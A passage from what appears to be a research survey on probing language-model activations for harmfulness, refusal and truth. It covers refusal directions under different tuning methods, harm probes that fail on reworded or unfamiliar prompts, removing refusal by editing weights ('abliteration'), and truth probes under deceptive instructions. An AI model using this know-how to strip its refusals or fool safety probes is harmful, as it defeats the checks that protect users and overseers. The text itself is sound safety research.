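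The averages fit the idea that tuning moved information, since the two versions have almost the same mean accuracy over the nine layers (94.5% for the base model and 94.4% for the tuned one). The tuned model does worse at layers 4 and 24 and better at layers 28 to 32. But differences of this size can also come from the classifiers. When Uehara and colleagues changed only how they chose the starting directions of the boundaries, accuracy on violence at layer 32 of the base model fell from 89.6% to 84.5%, a drop as large as the biggest gap between the two versions in the table.

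In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared the base and tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo 2 7B and OLMo 2 13B. They gave both models in each pair the same tokens, including the tuned model's chat template. The 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts came from one dataset, and a text-only baseline could tell the two kinds apart with an AUROC of up to 0.846. Linear probes scored 0.907 to 0.944 on the base models and 0.946 to 0.976 on the tuned ones.

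The tuned model had a higher AUROC in all 12 comparisons (three pairs at four depths), but only by 0.026 to 0.043. In Llama, AUROC rose from 0.915 to 0.958 at layer 9 and from 0.937 to 0.965 at layer 24. Converted to d', these gains are about 0.5 and 0.4. Tuning therefore seems to make harmful requests somewhat easier to separate at all four depths, without favouring any one depth. Lee and colleagues conclude that the separation comes mostly from pretraining. But their deepest probe was three quarters of the way through each model, so they could not have seen a rise like the one in the last layers of Qwen3.5-9B.

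### How the tuning method shapes refusal

"Tuning" covers several procedures, and if it builds structure, different procedures might build different structures. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, tested this on Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B, starting from the base version each time. They used three methods:

- Supervised fine-tuning.
- Reasoning-augmented fine-tuning, in which each example answer begins with written reasoning about whether the request is safe.
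- ORPO, which trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer.

Nguyen and colleagues then computed a refusal direction at every layer from 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. Du and colleagues had already found that tuned models' refusal directions differ from their base models'. Nguyen and colleagues found that these directions also depend on the tuning method. In all three models, the directions from supervised fine-tuning and ORPO were closer to each other than to the one from reasoning-augmented training.

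The training methods also differed in how the length of the refusal direction changed across layers. Activations tend to grow from layer to layer, so the researchers divided the length of each refusal direction by the average length of the activations at that layer. With supervised fine-tuning and ORPO, this relative length peaked at layers 22 to 27 in Llama and 22 to 30 in Qwen. With reasoning-augmented training, it rose gradually in both models and never peaked sharply. Gemma differed under ORPO, where the length kept growing into the late layers.

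Nguyen and colleagues also patched activations to find which components affect refusal. The components included attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, and MLP blocks, which transform each token's vector separately. In Llama after supervised fine-tuning, the largest effect came from one attention head in layer 30, which suppressed refusal (−0.33 on their scale). After reasoning-augmented training, the largest effect came from the MLP block in layer 31, which promoted refusal (+0.90). ORPO spread the effect over many MLP blocks. In Qwen, MLP blocks dominated after every training method, so the base model also shapes the mechanism.

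This is good evidence that refusal does not have one standard mechanism that any kind of tuning switches on. It is less clear how much of the difference comes from the training method, because the training data also differed. ORPO used 11,179 prompts from BeaverTails, while the other two methods shared 20,000 prompts, most of them harmless. The tuned models also differed in how well they refused, and stronger refusal might look different inside the model whatever the method. On StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests with and without jailbreaks, attacks on Llama succeeded 34.3% of the time after supervised fine-tuning, 6.7% after reasoning-augmented training and 1.2% after ORPO.

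The comparison between supervised and reasoning-augmented training used the same prompts for both, so it avoids the first problem, and it produced the clearest contrast. But a model that has learned to reason before answering doesn't need to settle on a refusal by the end of the prompt. That could explain its flatter profile without any deeper difference in how it refuses.

Nguyen and colleagues think tuning created only part of what they found. In almost every tuned model, patching already had a positive effect on refusal at the first layer, which they interpret as a sign that concepts of harm come from pretraining.

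### More consistent readings after tuning

Tuning might also make a model's representations more consistent, even where it adds no new information. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026) examined this in 16 models with up to 9 billion parameters. It used contrast-consistent search, which trains a linear probe without labels. The method pairs each statement once with "Yes" and once with "No", then looks for a direction along which the two scores add up to 1 and stay away from 0.5.

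The researchers applied the method to pairs of a harmful statement H and a safe statement S on the same topic. Some pairs differed only by the word "not". They measured contradictions with the index

CI = p(S, Yes) · p(H, Yes) + p(S, No) · p(H, No)

where p is the probe's score. If the probe gives the safe statement 0.92 with "Yes" and 0.08 with "No", and the harmful one 0.14 and 0.86, the index is 0.20. If every score is 0.5, it is 0.5. Among the larger models, which included base and tuned versions of Llama 3 and Gemma, the tuned ones had higher accuracy, lower contradiction and less variation between layers. Replacing "not" with the meaningless string "ttt" changed the index by 0.32 on average, so the readings depended on the negation.

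This is evidence that tuning makes the distinction between harmful and safe statements more orderly. It is weak evidence about which layers change, because Sadiekh and colleagues pooled the layers of different models instead of comparing each tuned layer with its base counterpart. Their tuned group also included models trained specifically to detect harm. Instruction-tuned models are also trained on many yes-or-no questions, so tuning may have done more to clarify the meaning of the added "Yes" and "No" than to clarify what counts as harmful.

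### Why the measures pick out different layers

Researchers who look for safety structure in tuned models do not find it in the same place.

| Measure | Model | Layers picked out, of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine gap, refined by scaling parameters (Li, Yao and colleagues) | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 6 to 12 |
| Probe accuracy (Uehara and colleagues) | Qwen3.5-9B, instruction-tuned | Highest at 30 |
| Relative length of the refusal direction (Nguyen and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B, supervised fine-tuning | 22 to 27 |
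| Effect of patching on refusal (Nguyen and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B, supervised fine-tuning | Lowest at 12, highest in the late layers |

Some of this disagreement comes from differences between the models and datasets. But the measures could disagree even on a single model, as a simple calculation shows for cosine similarity and probes. Suppose each activation is the sum of three parts: a vector c that all prompts share, a step of a/2 forwards or backwards along the direction that separates the two classes, and independent noise with standard deviation σ in each of d coordinates. If c is at right angles to that direction, a probe along the direction has d' = a/σ. The gap in cosine similarity between same-class and mixed pairs is about

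gap ≈ (a²/2) / (|c|² + a²/4 + dσ²)

With d = 4,096, σ = 1, |c|² = 4,096 and a = 4, the linear probe reaches an AUROC of 0.998, but the gap between the two cosine curves is only 0.001, or less than a tenth of a degree. The curves would look identical on a graph at that layer. If a later layer increases a to 40, the gap grows to 0.09, or about six degrees, while AUROC can barely rise.

The cosine curves can therefore diverge many layers after probes can first detect harmful requests. The near-zero angle doesn't establish Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the lower layers cannot identify malicious content. Zhou, Yu and colleagues' probes already worked well in the early layers of base and chat models. Both results make sense if tuning enlarges a distinction already present in the base model. That would still be new structure in particular layers, and the larger signal could strongly affect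 whether the model refuses, but it would not be a new ability to recognise harm.

The layer where a probe does best can also depend on how researchers score it. *UpSafe°C* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025) ranked layers by a linear probe's loss on held-out prompts, which reflects the probe's confidence as well as its accuracy, and selected the layers with the lowest loss for extra safety training. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this training raised the share of safe responses to jailbreaks from 65.2% to 90.8%. The selected layers were evidently useful to train, but probing a finished model cannot show whether alignment made them useful.

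Freezing acts on a layer's parameters, whereas cosine similarity and probes describe its activations, so it tests something different. For example, layer 10 might write a signal into the residual stream that a probe reads best at layer 20, after other layers have amplified it. Freezing layer 20 would not protect the parameters that produced the signal. Even freezing layer 10 might fail, because fine-tuning could change later layers so that they no longer use the signal. Whether freezing preserves refusal therefore depends on the new training data and on which other layers can still change. When Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the four original models on harmful examples with the models' published safety layers frozen, the models lost most of their refusals. The loss was similar when the same number of layers were frozen elsewhere.

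A single block may also contain layers with opposite effects. *SLDR* (2026) introduces a signed measure because strengthening some layers makes a model refuse more, while strengthening others makes it refuse less. Nguyen and colleagues found a further mismatch when they added the refusal direction to Gemma after reasoning-augmented training. Adding it at the five layers where it was relatively longest (22 to 26) cut the success rate of jailbreaks by 18.8 percentage points. Adding it at the five layers where patching had the largest effect, most of them much later, cut the rate by only 5.8 points. This may be partly because a change at an earlier layer passes through more of the network before the model answers.

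## The case that probes mostly read wording and data sources

Sceptics think a probe trained on harmful and harmless requests mostly detects which dataset a request came from, since the datasets differ in vocabulary, length and phrasing. The two views so far assume that it detects harm. A language model has to keep track of wording to predict the next token, so its activations carry these differences whether or not it recognises harm. A probe could therefore be nearly perfect at almost every layer just by detecting differences in how the datasets were written. Successful transfer from a base model to its tuned version would then be weak evidence that the probe detects harm, because the tuned model still has to represent the words of the prompt.

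It is harder to tell from wording whether a statement is true than whether a request is harmful. Sceptics about factual probes therefore argue that the probes depend on familiar phrasing and obvious falsehoods, and fail on the mistakes that models actually make.

### Harmfulness probes on unfamiliar datasets

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested harmfulness probes on seven chat models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The probes were support vector machines trained on the last layer's activations at the last token. Their accuracy was above 98% when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts.

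They then trained probes with Alpaca as the harmless source and either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions as the harmful one, and tested them on three datasets not used to train them. For three of the models, the table gives the percentage of prompts that the probes flagged as harmful.

| Model | Harmful training set | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
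| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 14.0 | 29.0 | 41.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 5.8 | 7.5 | 15.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | BeaverTailsEval | 14.4 | 13.0 | 16.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 5.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | BeaverTailsEval | 12.4 | 21.0 | 36.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | ForbiddenQuestions | 5.2 | 2.5 | 6.9 |

In nine of the 14 combinations of model and training set, the probe flagged a larger share of the harmless Dolly prompts than of the harmful HarmBench ones. A misplaced threshold is therefore probably not the main problem, though it could explain some of these failures. A plausible reason for them is that ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca and AdvBench mostly contain commands, so a probe that had learned to separate the two would put AdvBench on the harmless side.

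This is a severe test because each probe was trained on only one harmful and one harmless source, so it could learn any difference between the two instead of harm. Cao and colleagues used two sources of each kind, and their probes still ranked requests from unseen sources fairly well.

### Word counts, cleaned prompts and reworded prompts

As a text-only baseline, Wang and colleagues trained naive Bayes classifiers, which multiply the probabilities of a prompt's words and short phrases appearing in harmful and in harmless training prompts. When trained and tested within the same dataset, the classifiers were 84% to 100% accurate, and mostly above 95%. A near-perfect probe score on these datasets is therefore very weak evidence that the model represents harm. The baseline's accuracy doesn't show that the probes rely on the same features, though, since two methods can succeed on an easy task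 for different reasons.

In the next, more direct experiment, GPT-4o replaced the harmful terms in each prompt with innocent ones and kept the grammar unchanged, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still classified most of these cleaned prompts as harmful. On Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on Alpaca and AdvBench classified only 20.6% of the cleaned AdvBench prompts as harmless. After GPT-4o also reworded the cleaned prompts, the figure rose to 96.0%. For HarmBench, the figure rose from 21.0% to 98.0%.

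The first result is strong evidence that these probes relied on phrasing, even allowing for some odd replacements (one example in the instructions turns "launder money" into "lauder clothes"). The second is weaker than it looks, because the reworded prompts are harmless and these probes tended to label anything unfamiliar harmless, including most of HarmBench. The experiment didn't include harmful requests from the same dataset in new phrasing. If the probe had labeled those harmless too, the result on the reworded prompts would only have shown that it doesn't flag unfamiliar text.

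Individual words also affected the probes. They flagged 40% to 80% of the prompts in the safe half of XSTest, which are harmless but contain alarming words.

Wang and colleagues found the same weaknesses with other kinds of probe and other layers. An MLP with 100 hidden units did no better on cleaned prompts than the linear classifiers. In three models, first-layer probes scored 94% to 98% when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets. When trained on BeaverTailsEval and tested on AdvBench, the probes caught 23% to 33% of harmful prompts at the first layer and 32% to 46% at a middle layer, so later processing improved transfer, but not by much.

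Wang and colleagues describe the tuned models as marginally better than the base models on unseen data, but their figures show this for only one of three pairs. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probe caught 46.7% of AdvBench prompts on the base model and 41.7% on the tuned one. Probes trained this way weren't measuring a model's recognition of harm, so they would miss any improvement in it from tuning.

When Wang and colleagues asked the same models whether a prompt was safe, three of them classified at least 96.5% of the HarmBench and AdvBench prompts and 99.8% of the harmless ones correctly. The models could therefore recognise harm in these prompts, but the probes had relied on easier clues. Wang and colleagues also plotted the activations in two dimensions and found that harmful and cleaned prompts clustered together. But such a plot keeps only the directions in which activations vary most, so it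 could easily hide a smaller difference that tracks harm.

### Why even an untrained network can support a good probe

A probe can succeed on such datasets without any learning by the model. In a network with random weights, attention spreads almost evenly over the tokens, so the vector at the last token contains roughly an average of all the tokens before it. Leave aside word order and the last token's own vector. Let c_v be the number of times token v occurs in a prompt of T tokens, and m_v the fixed vector that the random weights assign to it. Then

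h ≈ (1/T) Σ c_v m_v

and the score of a linear probe is

w · h ≈ (1/T) Σ c_v (w · m_v)

where both sums run over the vocabulary. Every occurrence of a token adds the same amount, w · m_v, wherever it appears. This is a word-count classifier. With 4,096 dimensions and random vectors, a probe can give each token any weight it likes as long as the training prompts contain fewer than 4,096 distinct tokens. It can learn that "bomb" and "hack" count towards harm and "recipe" counts against it, from a network that has learned nothing about bombs.

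The calculation also shows that separate word weights can't distinguish true from false statements when every city and every country appears equally often in both. Their sum has the same average for both classes, because the truth of "Paris is in France" depends on the combination of names. A probe can score well on such data only if the model has connected the two names, so a high score for truth is harder to dismiss than a high score for harm.

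### Harmfulness probes under stricter comparisons

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) shows that how well wording alone predicts a label varies between properties. A text-only classifier reached an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98 on toxicity and jailbreak datasets, but a probe beat the text-only classifier by 13 points on sentiment. The text-only score also depends partly on the amount of training data. On toxicity, it was 0.904 with about 5,000 labelled examples and 0.836 with 500, so a probe can seem to add more information when both methods have little training data.

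*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) trained a word-based classifier and a probe that weights tokens by attention on the same synthetic conversations. The probe generalised significantly better to the evaluation datasets, which is the opposite of what Wang and colleagues' results would suggest.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) turns the comparison into a rule: a probe is evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that it beats both the most common class and a classifier trained on the prompt's text. The quantity it reports is

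h_adds = peak probe accuracy − accuracy of the strongest baseline

Requiring a probe to beat a baseline built on single words and word pairs is a sensible minimum, but it can be too lenient or too strict. It is too lenient when the probe's score is its peak over many layers, or when the probe relies on longer patterns of phrasing that the baseline misses. It may be too strict on a dataset where harm and vocabulary coincide, because a probe that only ties with the baseline might still be reading harm.

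Probes still find a smaller but real signal when harmful and harmless prompts are better matched. Tsatsos's probes clearly beat the text-only baseline on XSTest, but on the second prompt set the margin was 0.03 to 0.20 AUROC, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. The main results of Cao and colleagues also held for pairs of requests of matched length, so length does not explain them. The near-perfect separation that studies report when harmful and harmless prompts come from different datasets disappears when the prompts are better matched.

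### Asking the model to classify the request

Models can recognise harmful prompts when asked, so a probe might work better if it reads the activations just after the model is asked. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, tested this on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B with 13 datasets of jailbreaks, prompt injections (instructions hidden in the input to hijack the model), harmful requests and ordinary chat. They trained each probe on 12 datasets and tested it on the remaining one. After the user's message, they added an instruction telling the model to begin its reply by labelling the input, and they read the activation at the instruction's last token.

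Averaged over the nine datasets with malicious prompts, the probe on Llama had these AUROCs:

| Added text | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.898 |
| Instruction to read the message carefully | 0.893 |
| Instruction to label it A or B | 0.934 |
| Instruction to label it malicious or benign | 0.936 |

Gemma gained about as much, while Qwen, which started higher, gained little. The labels A and B have no stated meaning, so the improvement didn't come from words like "malicious" in the prompt. David and Fomin conclude that merely asking a model to classify makes the distinction transfer more easily to a new dataset.

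David and Fomin's results without added text are at least as relevant to the sceptical case. Their Llama probe scored 0.809 on HarmBench and 0.983 on AdvBench, though it had trained on neither. Training on a dozen sources seems to remove many of the accidental clues that a probe can use when it trains on only two. But malicious datasets also share stock phrases, and a probe that learns these will generalise to other datasets that contain them. David and Fomin therefore don't claim that their probes detect harmfulness itself.

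Gemma is a particularly clear example of how much a "harmfulness direction" can depend on its dataset. Without added text, the directions from different attack datasets were nearly orthogonal, with a mean cosine similarity of only 0.18. Adding a classification instruction raised this to 0.90. A direction averaged over all but one of the datasets separated the remaining one with an AUROC of 0.74 without the instruction and about 0.93 with it. For Llama and Qwen, the AUROC was already 0.93 and 0.96 without the instruction.

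The Llama probe missed most HarmBench prompts when few false positives were allowed, a weakness that AUROC doesn't show. With the threshold set to flag only 1% of harmless prompts, it caught 24.2% of HarmBench without added text, 44.8% with the malicious-or-benign instruction and 4.5% with the A-or-B one. The meaningful labels evidently matter for the clearest cases, even though they make no difference to the overall ranking.

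### Truth probes on altered statements

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) changed the form of factual statements while trying to preserve their meaning. They added typos or stray punctuation, rearranged sentences into Yoda's word order ("Much to learn, you still have"), and translated them into French and Spanish. They also negated statements, which flips the label. They did not test free paraphrases because these are hard to produce automatically without changing the meaning. Nine of their ten models were instruction-tuned.

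They trained new probes on each altered dataset, so a lower score means that the activations at that layer and token separate true from false statements less well, not just that a boundary learned from the original data no longer fits. They compared a linear probe, a nonlinear probe and P(True), which is the probability the model gives when asked whether a statement is correct.

To measure how unusual a statement looks, they used perplexity:

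PPL(u) = exp( −(1/N) Σ log P(u_i | u_1, …, u_{i−1}) )

Here u_i is the ith of N tokens, and P is the probability the model assigns to it given the preceding tokens. Perplexity is higher when the model assigns the text a lower probability. Haller and colleagues then fitted a line to AUROC against mean perplexity. The table gives the slopes for simple true and false statements in five tuned models. A more negative slope means AUROC falls faster as perplexity rises.

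| Model | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.00 | −0.07 | −0.08 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.49 | −0.45 | −0.71 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.46 | −0.43 | −0.64 |
| OLMo-2-13B | −0.69 | −0.62 | −0.70 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −0.98 | −1.53 | −0.37 |

All three methods started at 0.96 or higher on Llama-3.1-8B and declined as the statements became stranger. Linear and nonlinear probes declined at similar rates in most models, so using a curved boundary doesn't recover the lost performance. On MMLU exam questions, the 8B model's slopes were about −1.8 to −2.0, and the decline was nearly the same on just the questions the model answered correctly.

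The slopes are hard to compare between models. Haller and colleagues call them standardised, but a fully standardised slope with one predictor can't be below −1, and some of theirs are. If a stronger model finds a typo less surprising, the same loss of AUROC gives it a steeper slope. Gemma's linear slopes were 0.00 with an error of 0.00 on all four datasets, which might reflect robustness or a probe that had learned nothing.

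The probes may also have missed information that the 70B model kept, because the model's own true-or-false judgments worsened much more slowly than the probes' did. Haller and colleagues tested only six of the model's 80 layers, with none between layer 28 and the eighth from the end, and chose the best one using the original statements. If unusual text takes more layers to process, the truth of an altered statement could become readable at a layer they didn't test.

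Some alterations also change more than appearance, since a typo in a chemical symbol can make a true statement false. Translation is better evidence that the representation depends on wording, because it lowered AUROC sharply without raising perplexity. Negation is evidence against this, because it left both activation probes unaffected, though it lowered P(True). Overall, the experiments show that models represent truth less reliably in unfamiliar text, but not that truth probes read wording instead of truth.

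### Plausible falsehoods and the model's own mistakes

Many datasets contain absurd falsehoods, such as a flying zebra. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues, 2025) first repeated a 2023 experiment by Azaria and Mitchell on Llama-2-7B and OPT-6.7B, neither of which is instruction-tuned. An MLP probe trained on all topics but one classified statements on the remaining topic with 83% accuracy at Llama's layer 16. The same probe reached only 54% on BERT, an older and smaller model, so wording alone reveals little about whether a statement is true.

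They then built harder falsehoods from alternatives that the model rated as plausible, changing "Tantalum has the symbol Cs", for example, to "Tantalum has the symbol Tm". On the new statements, the probe reached 74% accuracy when trained on the old data and 77% when trained on the new. Much of the signal survived even though the model often assigned the false statements a higher probability than the true ones, so the probe can't have relied on likelihood alone. Accuracy fell unevenly across topics. On animals, it fell from 79% to 58% or 63%, depending on the training data, but that topic had only 116 statements.

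Probes did worse on answers that the models wrote themselves. Servedio and colleagues sampled ten answers to each TriviaQA question, kept the questions that the model got right about half the time, and had GPT-4o mini label the answers. The probes' average accuracy was at most 59% on Llama and 58% on OPT, and adjusting the threshold didn't help.

This selection makes the test fair because each question has about as many right answers as wrong ones, so a probe can't succeed by recognising easy questions. It also makes the test unusually hard because the model's answers vary most on these questions, so there may be little for a probe to detect. The result doesn't rule out a clear signal for confident mistakes or a better one in tuned models.

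### Whether a model's own activations are special

If a correctness probe mostly detects easy questions, another model's activations should work just as well. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested this on tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They trained probes to predict whether one model would answer a question correctly. Some probes used that model's own activations at the question's last token, and others used those of another model given the same question.

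On the full test sets, a model's own activations had no consistent advantage, but Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between the models was hiding one. On factual questions, any two models were both right or both wrong about 80% of the time, so a signal of one model's success also predicts the other's. The researchers kept the trained probes but scored them only on questions that exactly one of the two models got right.

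There, a model's own activations did better in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset. When the larger Qwen3-32B was added for comparison, the advantage of using a model's own activations averaged 0.015 to 0.034 AUROC across layers for the three smaller models. It was close to zero in early layers and became consistently positive starting somewhere around layers 10 to 15. Mathematics showed no such advantage at any layer, perhaps because the difficulty of a calculation is visible in the problem, while recall of a fact depends on the model.

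The factual advantage is real but very small. The published figures imply that the models' own probes averaged only about 0.50 to 0.57 on these TriviaQA questions, little better than guessing. The comparison also puts the other model's probe at a disadvantage. That probe has learned to predict that the target will answer correctly when there are signs that the other model will, but on these questions the other model succeeds exactly when the target fails. This mismatch may account for some of the gap.

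Ashuach and colleagues also replaced each question with a sentence listing only its names and nouns. Probes on this stripped text kept 54% to 75% of their above-chance performance on the factual datasets and 76% on the MATH dataset, but fell to chance on GSM1K, a set of arithmetic word problems. Much of the signal in a factual correctness probe apparently comes from how familiar the model is with the people and places in the question. That familiarity is partly information about the model, but models trained on similar text will be familiar with mostly the same names.

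## At which layers factual and safety content become readable

In instruction-tuned models, probes for factual content and for harmful content usually improve up to about the middle of the network and then level off. In the studies compared here, the best layer lies between 38% and 83% of the way through the model. The ranges for facts and for harm overlap, so there is no good reason to think that one kind of content becomes readable before the other. Researchers have mostly measured the two separately, with different labels, tokens and datasets, and these choices alone can shift the best layer considerably.

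### Known and unknown facts

Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, asked five tuned models about 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia, in Arabic and English, and sampled eight answers to each question. They counted a fact as known to a model if at least 75% of that model's answers were right. For three of the models, they trained linear probes on 2,500 known facts and 2,500 facts the model never got right. The probes read the template's last token.

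AUROC peaked at 0.953 in Llama-3.1-8B (layer 16 of 32), 0.923 in Gemma-4-12B (layer 33 of 48) and 0.890 in Gemma-4-31B (layer 39 of 60). The peaks were 50% to 69% of the way through the models, and all three curves were roughly flat from the middle onwards. The test left out facts that a model only sometimes gets right, which made the task easier, so a probe would probably do worse on a full set of questions.

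Aijaz and colleagues' probe had an AUROC of about 0.5 at layer 0, which they treat as evidence that it doesn't rely on surface clues. But if layer 0 is the token embedding, as it usually is, no other result was possible. The same applies to Zhou, Yu and colleagues' classifiers.

The other controls are more informative. Question length gave an AUROC of at most 0.58, and the popularity of the Wikipedia article gave at most 0.60. Matching the lengths of known and unknown questions lowered the largest model's AUROC from 0.890 to 0.831. But none of these controls uses the question's wording. If a model often guesses countries correctly but almost never guesses exact dates correctly, a probe could score well by recognising the kind of answer a question calls for.

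### True and false information in the prompt

In *DePass*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained truth probes on six tuned Llama and Qwen models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The probes were part of a method for tracing an activation back to the input tokens that contributed to it. Each prompt gave the model a true or false piece of information, asked a question and ended with "The answer is:". A logistic regression probe at the final token predicted whether the information was true. Its accuracy rose with depth and often passed 90% in the middle-to-late layers.

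This label differs slightly from the truth of a statement on its own. By the final token, the model has started to compute an answer, so a probe could succeed by detecting whether the supplied information agrees with that answer. This might be why accuracy kept rising into the later layers.

The probes also helped to find misleading text. False information cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on CounterFact, a set of factual questions, from 61% to 3%. Removing the tokens that the probes flagged raised it to 16%. When Hong and colleagues instead traced the flagged activations back to their source tokens and removed those, accuracy returned to 59%. The activations evidently helped to locate the false information even though the model's answers followed it. These results are weak evidence about individual layers, however, because the method averages the probes from layer 10 onwards. Layer 10 is about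 a third of the way through Llama-3.1-8B but only an eighth of the way through the 80-layer Llama-3.1-70B.

### Truth readings under deceptive instructions

In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it to judge factual statements under instructions to be honest, to be deceptive and answer incorrectly, or simply to answer. Under the deceptive instruction, Llama's accuracy on simple statements fell from 97% to 10%, so it mostly followed the instruction. It did so less consistently on negated statements, where accuracy fell from 93% to 32%.

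Under all three instructions, linear probes predicted "True" or "False" well from the last token before the answer. Accuracy peaked near layer 14 of 32 in Llama and layer 21 of 42 in Gemma. When Long and colleagues tested the same probes on statements joined by "and" or "or" and on less tidy claims, Llama's peak moved to layer 16.

They conclude that the factual signal survives the deceptive instruction and that later layers switch the answer. The probes can't establish this. Long and colleagues trained a separate probe for each instruction, and under the deceptive one the label was the false answer the model was supposed to give. Reversing every label only changes the signs of a linear probe's weights:

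1 − σ(w · x + b) = σ(−w · x − b)

The same boundary therefore predicts the truth and the instructed lie equally well. We would expect high accuracy whether the activations encode the statement's truth or the answer the model is about to give. A probe trained under the honest instruction and tested without retraining under the deceptive one could distinguish these possibilities. Its AUROC should stay high if it detects truth, but fall far below 0.5 if it detects the coming answer.

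Long and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. At each layer, they compared the average features under honest, neutral and deceptive instructions. The honest and neutral averages stayed close throughout, with a cosine similarity above 0.95. In Llama, the deceptive average moved away sharply between layers 10 and 16. The gap was largest at layer 16 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma.

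The instruction therefore has its largest effect at about the depth where the probes perform best, which is some evidence against the idea that only later layers handle the deception. But each average includes both true and false statements, so the shift could reflect the instruction itself without changing the distinction between true and false.

### Harmful text across the layers

In *LLM Safety From Within*, Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) built SIREN, a detector of harmful text that combines activations from every layer. They first trained a linear probe at each layer on seven public safety datasets of prompts and model responses, averaging the activations over all tokens. They scored the probes by F1, which combines the share of flagged texts that are harmful with the share of harmful texts that are flagged. In Qwen3-4B, the middle layers did best, at about 79%, and the last layer did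 worse. Jiao and colleagues suggest that the final layers convert abstract content back into next-token predictions, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

The full detector scored 86.7%, about 8 points above the best single layer. Jiao and colleagues attribute the gain to combining layers. However, the detector also used an MLP, while the single-layer probes were linear, so some of the gain may come from the more flexible classifier.

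The last layer's disadvantage was much smaller in *Geometry-Lite* (Sim and Park, 2026), which tested nine tuned Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with about 1 to 70 billion parameters on seven safety benchmarks. The probes read the last prompt token. On average, the best single layer reached an AUROC of 0.941 and the last layer 0.933. The difference was about 0.015 in the three Gemma models and at most 0.005 in the other six, including Llama-3.1-8B, which showed no difference.

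Sim and Park also asked whether the useful signal lies in where a prompt sits at each layer or in how it moves between layers. They fitted boundaries between safe and unsafe prompts at every layer and recorded each prompt's margin, a score positive on the safe side and negative on the unsafe side. They summarised the sequence of margins in different ways and trained a classifier on each set of summaries.

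| Summaries of the margins | AUROC, familiar benchmarks | AUROC, held-out benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Level, such as the final margin or the share of layers on the unsafe side | 0.954 | 0.898 |
| Movement towards the unsafe side between layers | 0.900 | 0.795 |
| Shape, such as the first crossing of the boundary | 0.851 | 0.776 |
| All three | 0.955 | 0.898 |

A simple model shows why the level can matter so much more. Suppose a prompt has a constant margin s plus some noise ε at each layer:

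m(ℓ) = s + ε(ℓ), so m(ℓ + 1) − m(ℓ) = ε(ℓ + 1) − ε(ℓ)

Taking the difference between layers removes s, the part that separates safe prompts from unsafe ones. A residual stream probably contains something like s, because whatever one layer adds stays in the running sum unless later layers cancel it. Real margins drift across layers, so the changes carry some signal. But Sim and Park found that on the hardest held-out benchmarks, the classes were only about 12% as far apart in late-layer changes as in late-layer levels.

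The comparison somewhat favours level, which had 21 summaries, over movement, which had 6. Each layer also has its own boundaries, so part of the movement comes from comparing scores on different scales. Even so, the results suggest that harm stays readable in later layers rather than appearing at one layer and then fading. A prompt that looks unsafe halfway through the model usually still looks unsafe near the end.

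Sim and Park's full method, which uses all the layers together, still did better than the best single layer. With a threshold that flagged 5% of safe prompts, it caught 75% of unsafe ones, while the single layer caught 69%. On a benchmark left out of training, the single-layer probe's AUROC fell to 0.842 on average, so the layer and decision boundary that work best on one set of benchmarks can be a poor choice for another.

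### Base, tuned and refusal-removed models

*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) compared the base, tuned and "abliterated" versions of four models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. The abliterated versions' weights were edited to remove the refusal direction. Each probe was a single direction fitted to 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and 100 harmless ones from Alpaca. Its input was the maximum of each activation coordinate over the prompt's tokens, without a chat template.

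The mean AUROC was 0.982 over all 12 models, and the abliterated models were within 0.003 of the tuned ones. Removing the refusal direction therefore left harmful requests about as easy to detect, which supports the view that a model can represent a request as harmful without refusing it.

In three of the four model families, directions fitted on the base model to detect harmful prompts lost at most 0.010 AUROC when applied to the tuned model. In Gemma-3, harm was still readable after tuning, but tuning had rotated the direction by 73 degrees. The base direction reached an AUROC of 0.922 on the tuned model, compared with 0.979 for the tuned model's own direction. At a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless prompts, the base direction caught only 18% of harmful ones, compared with 75% for the tuned model's direction.

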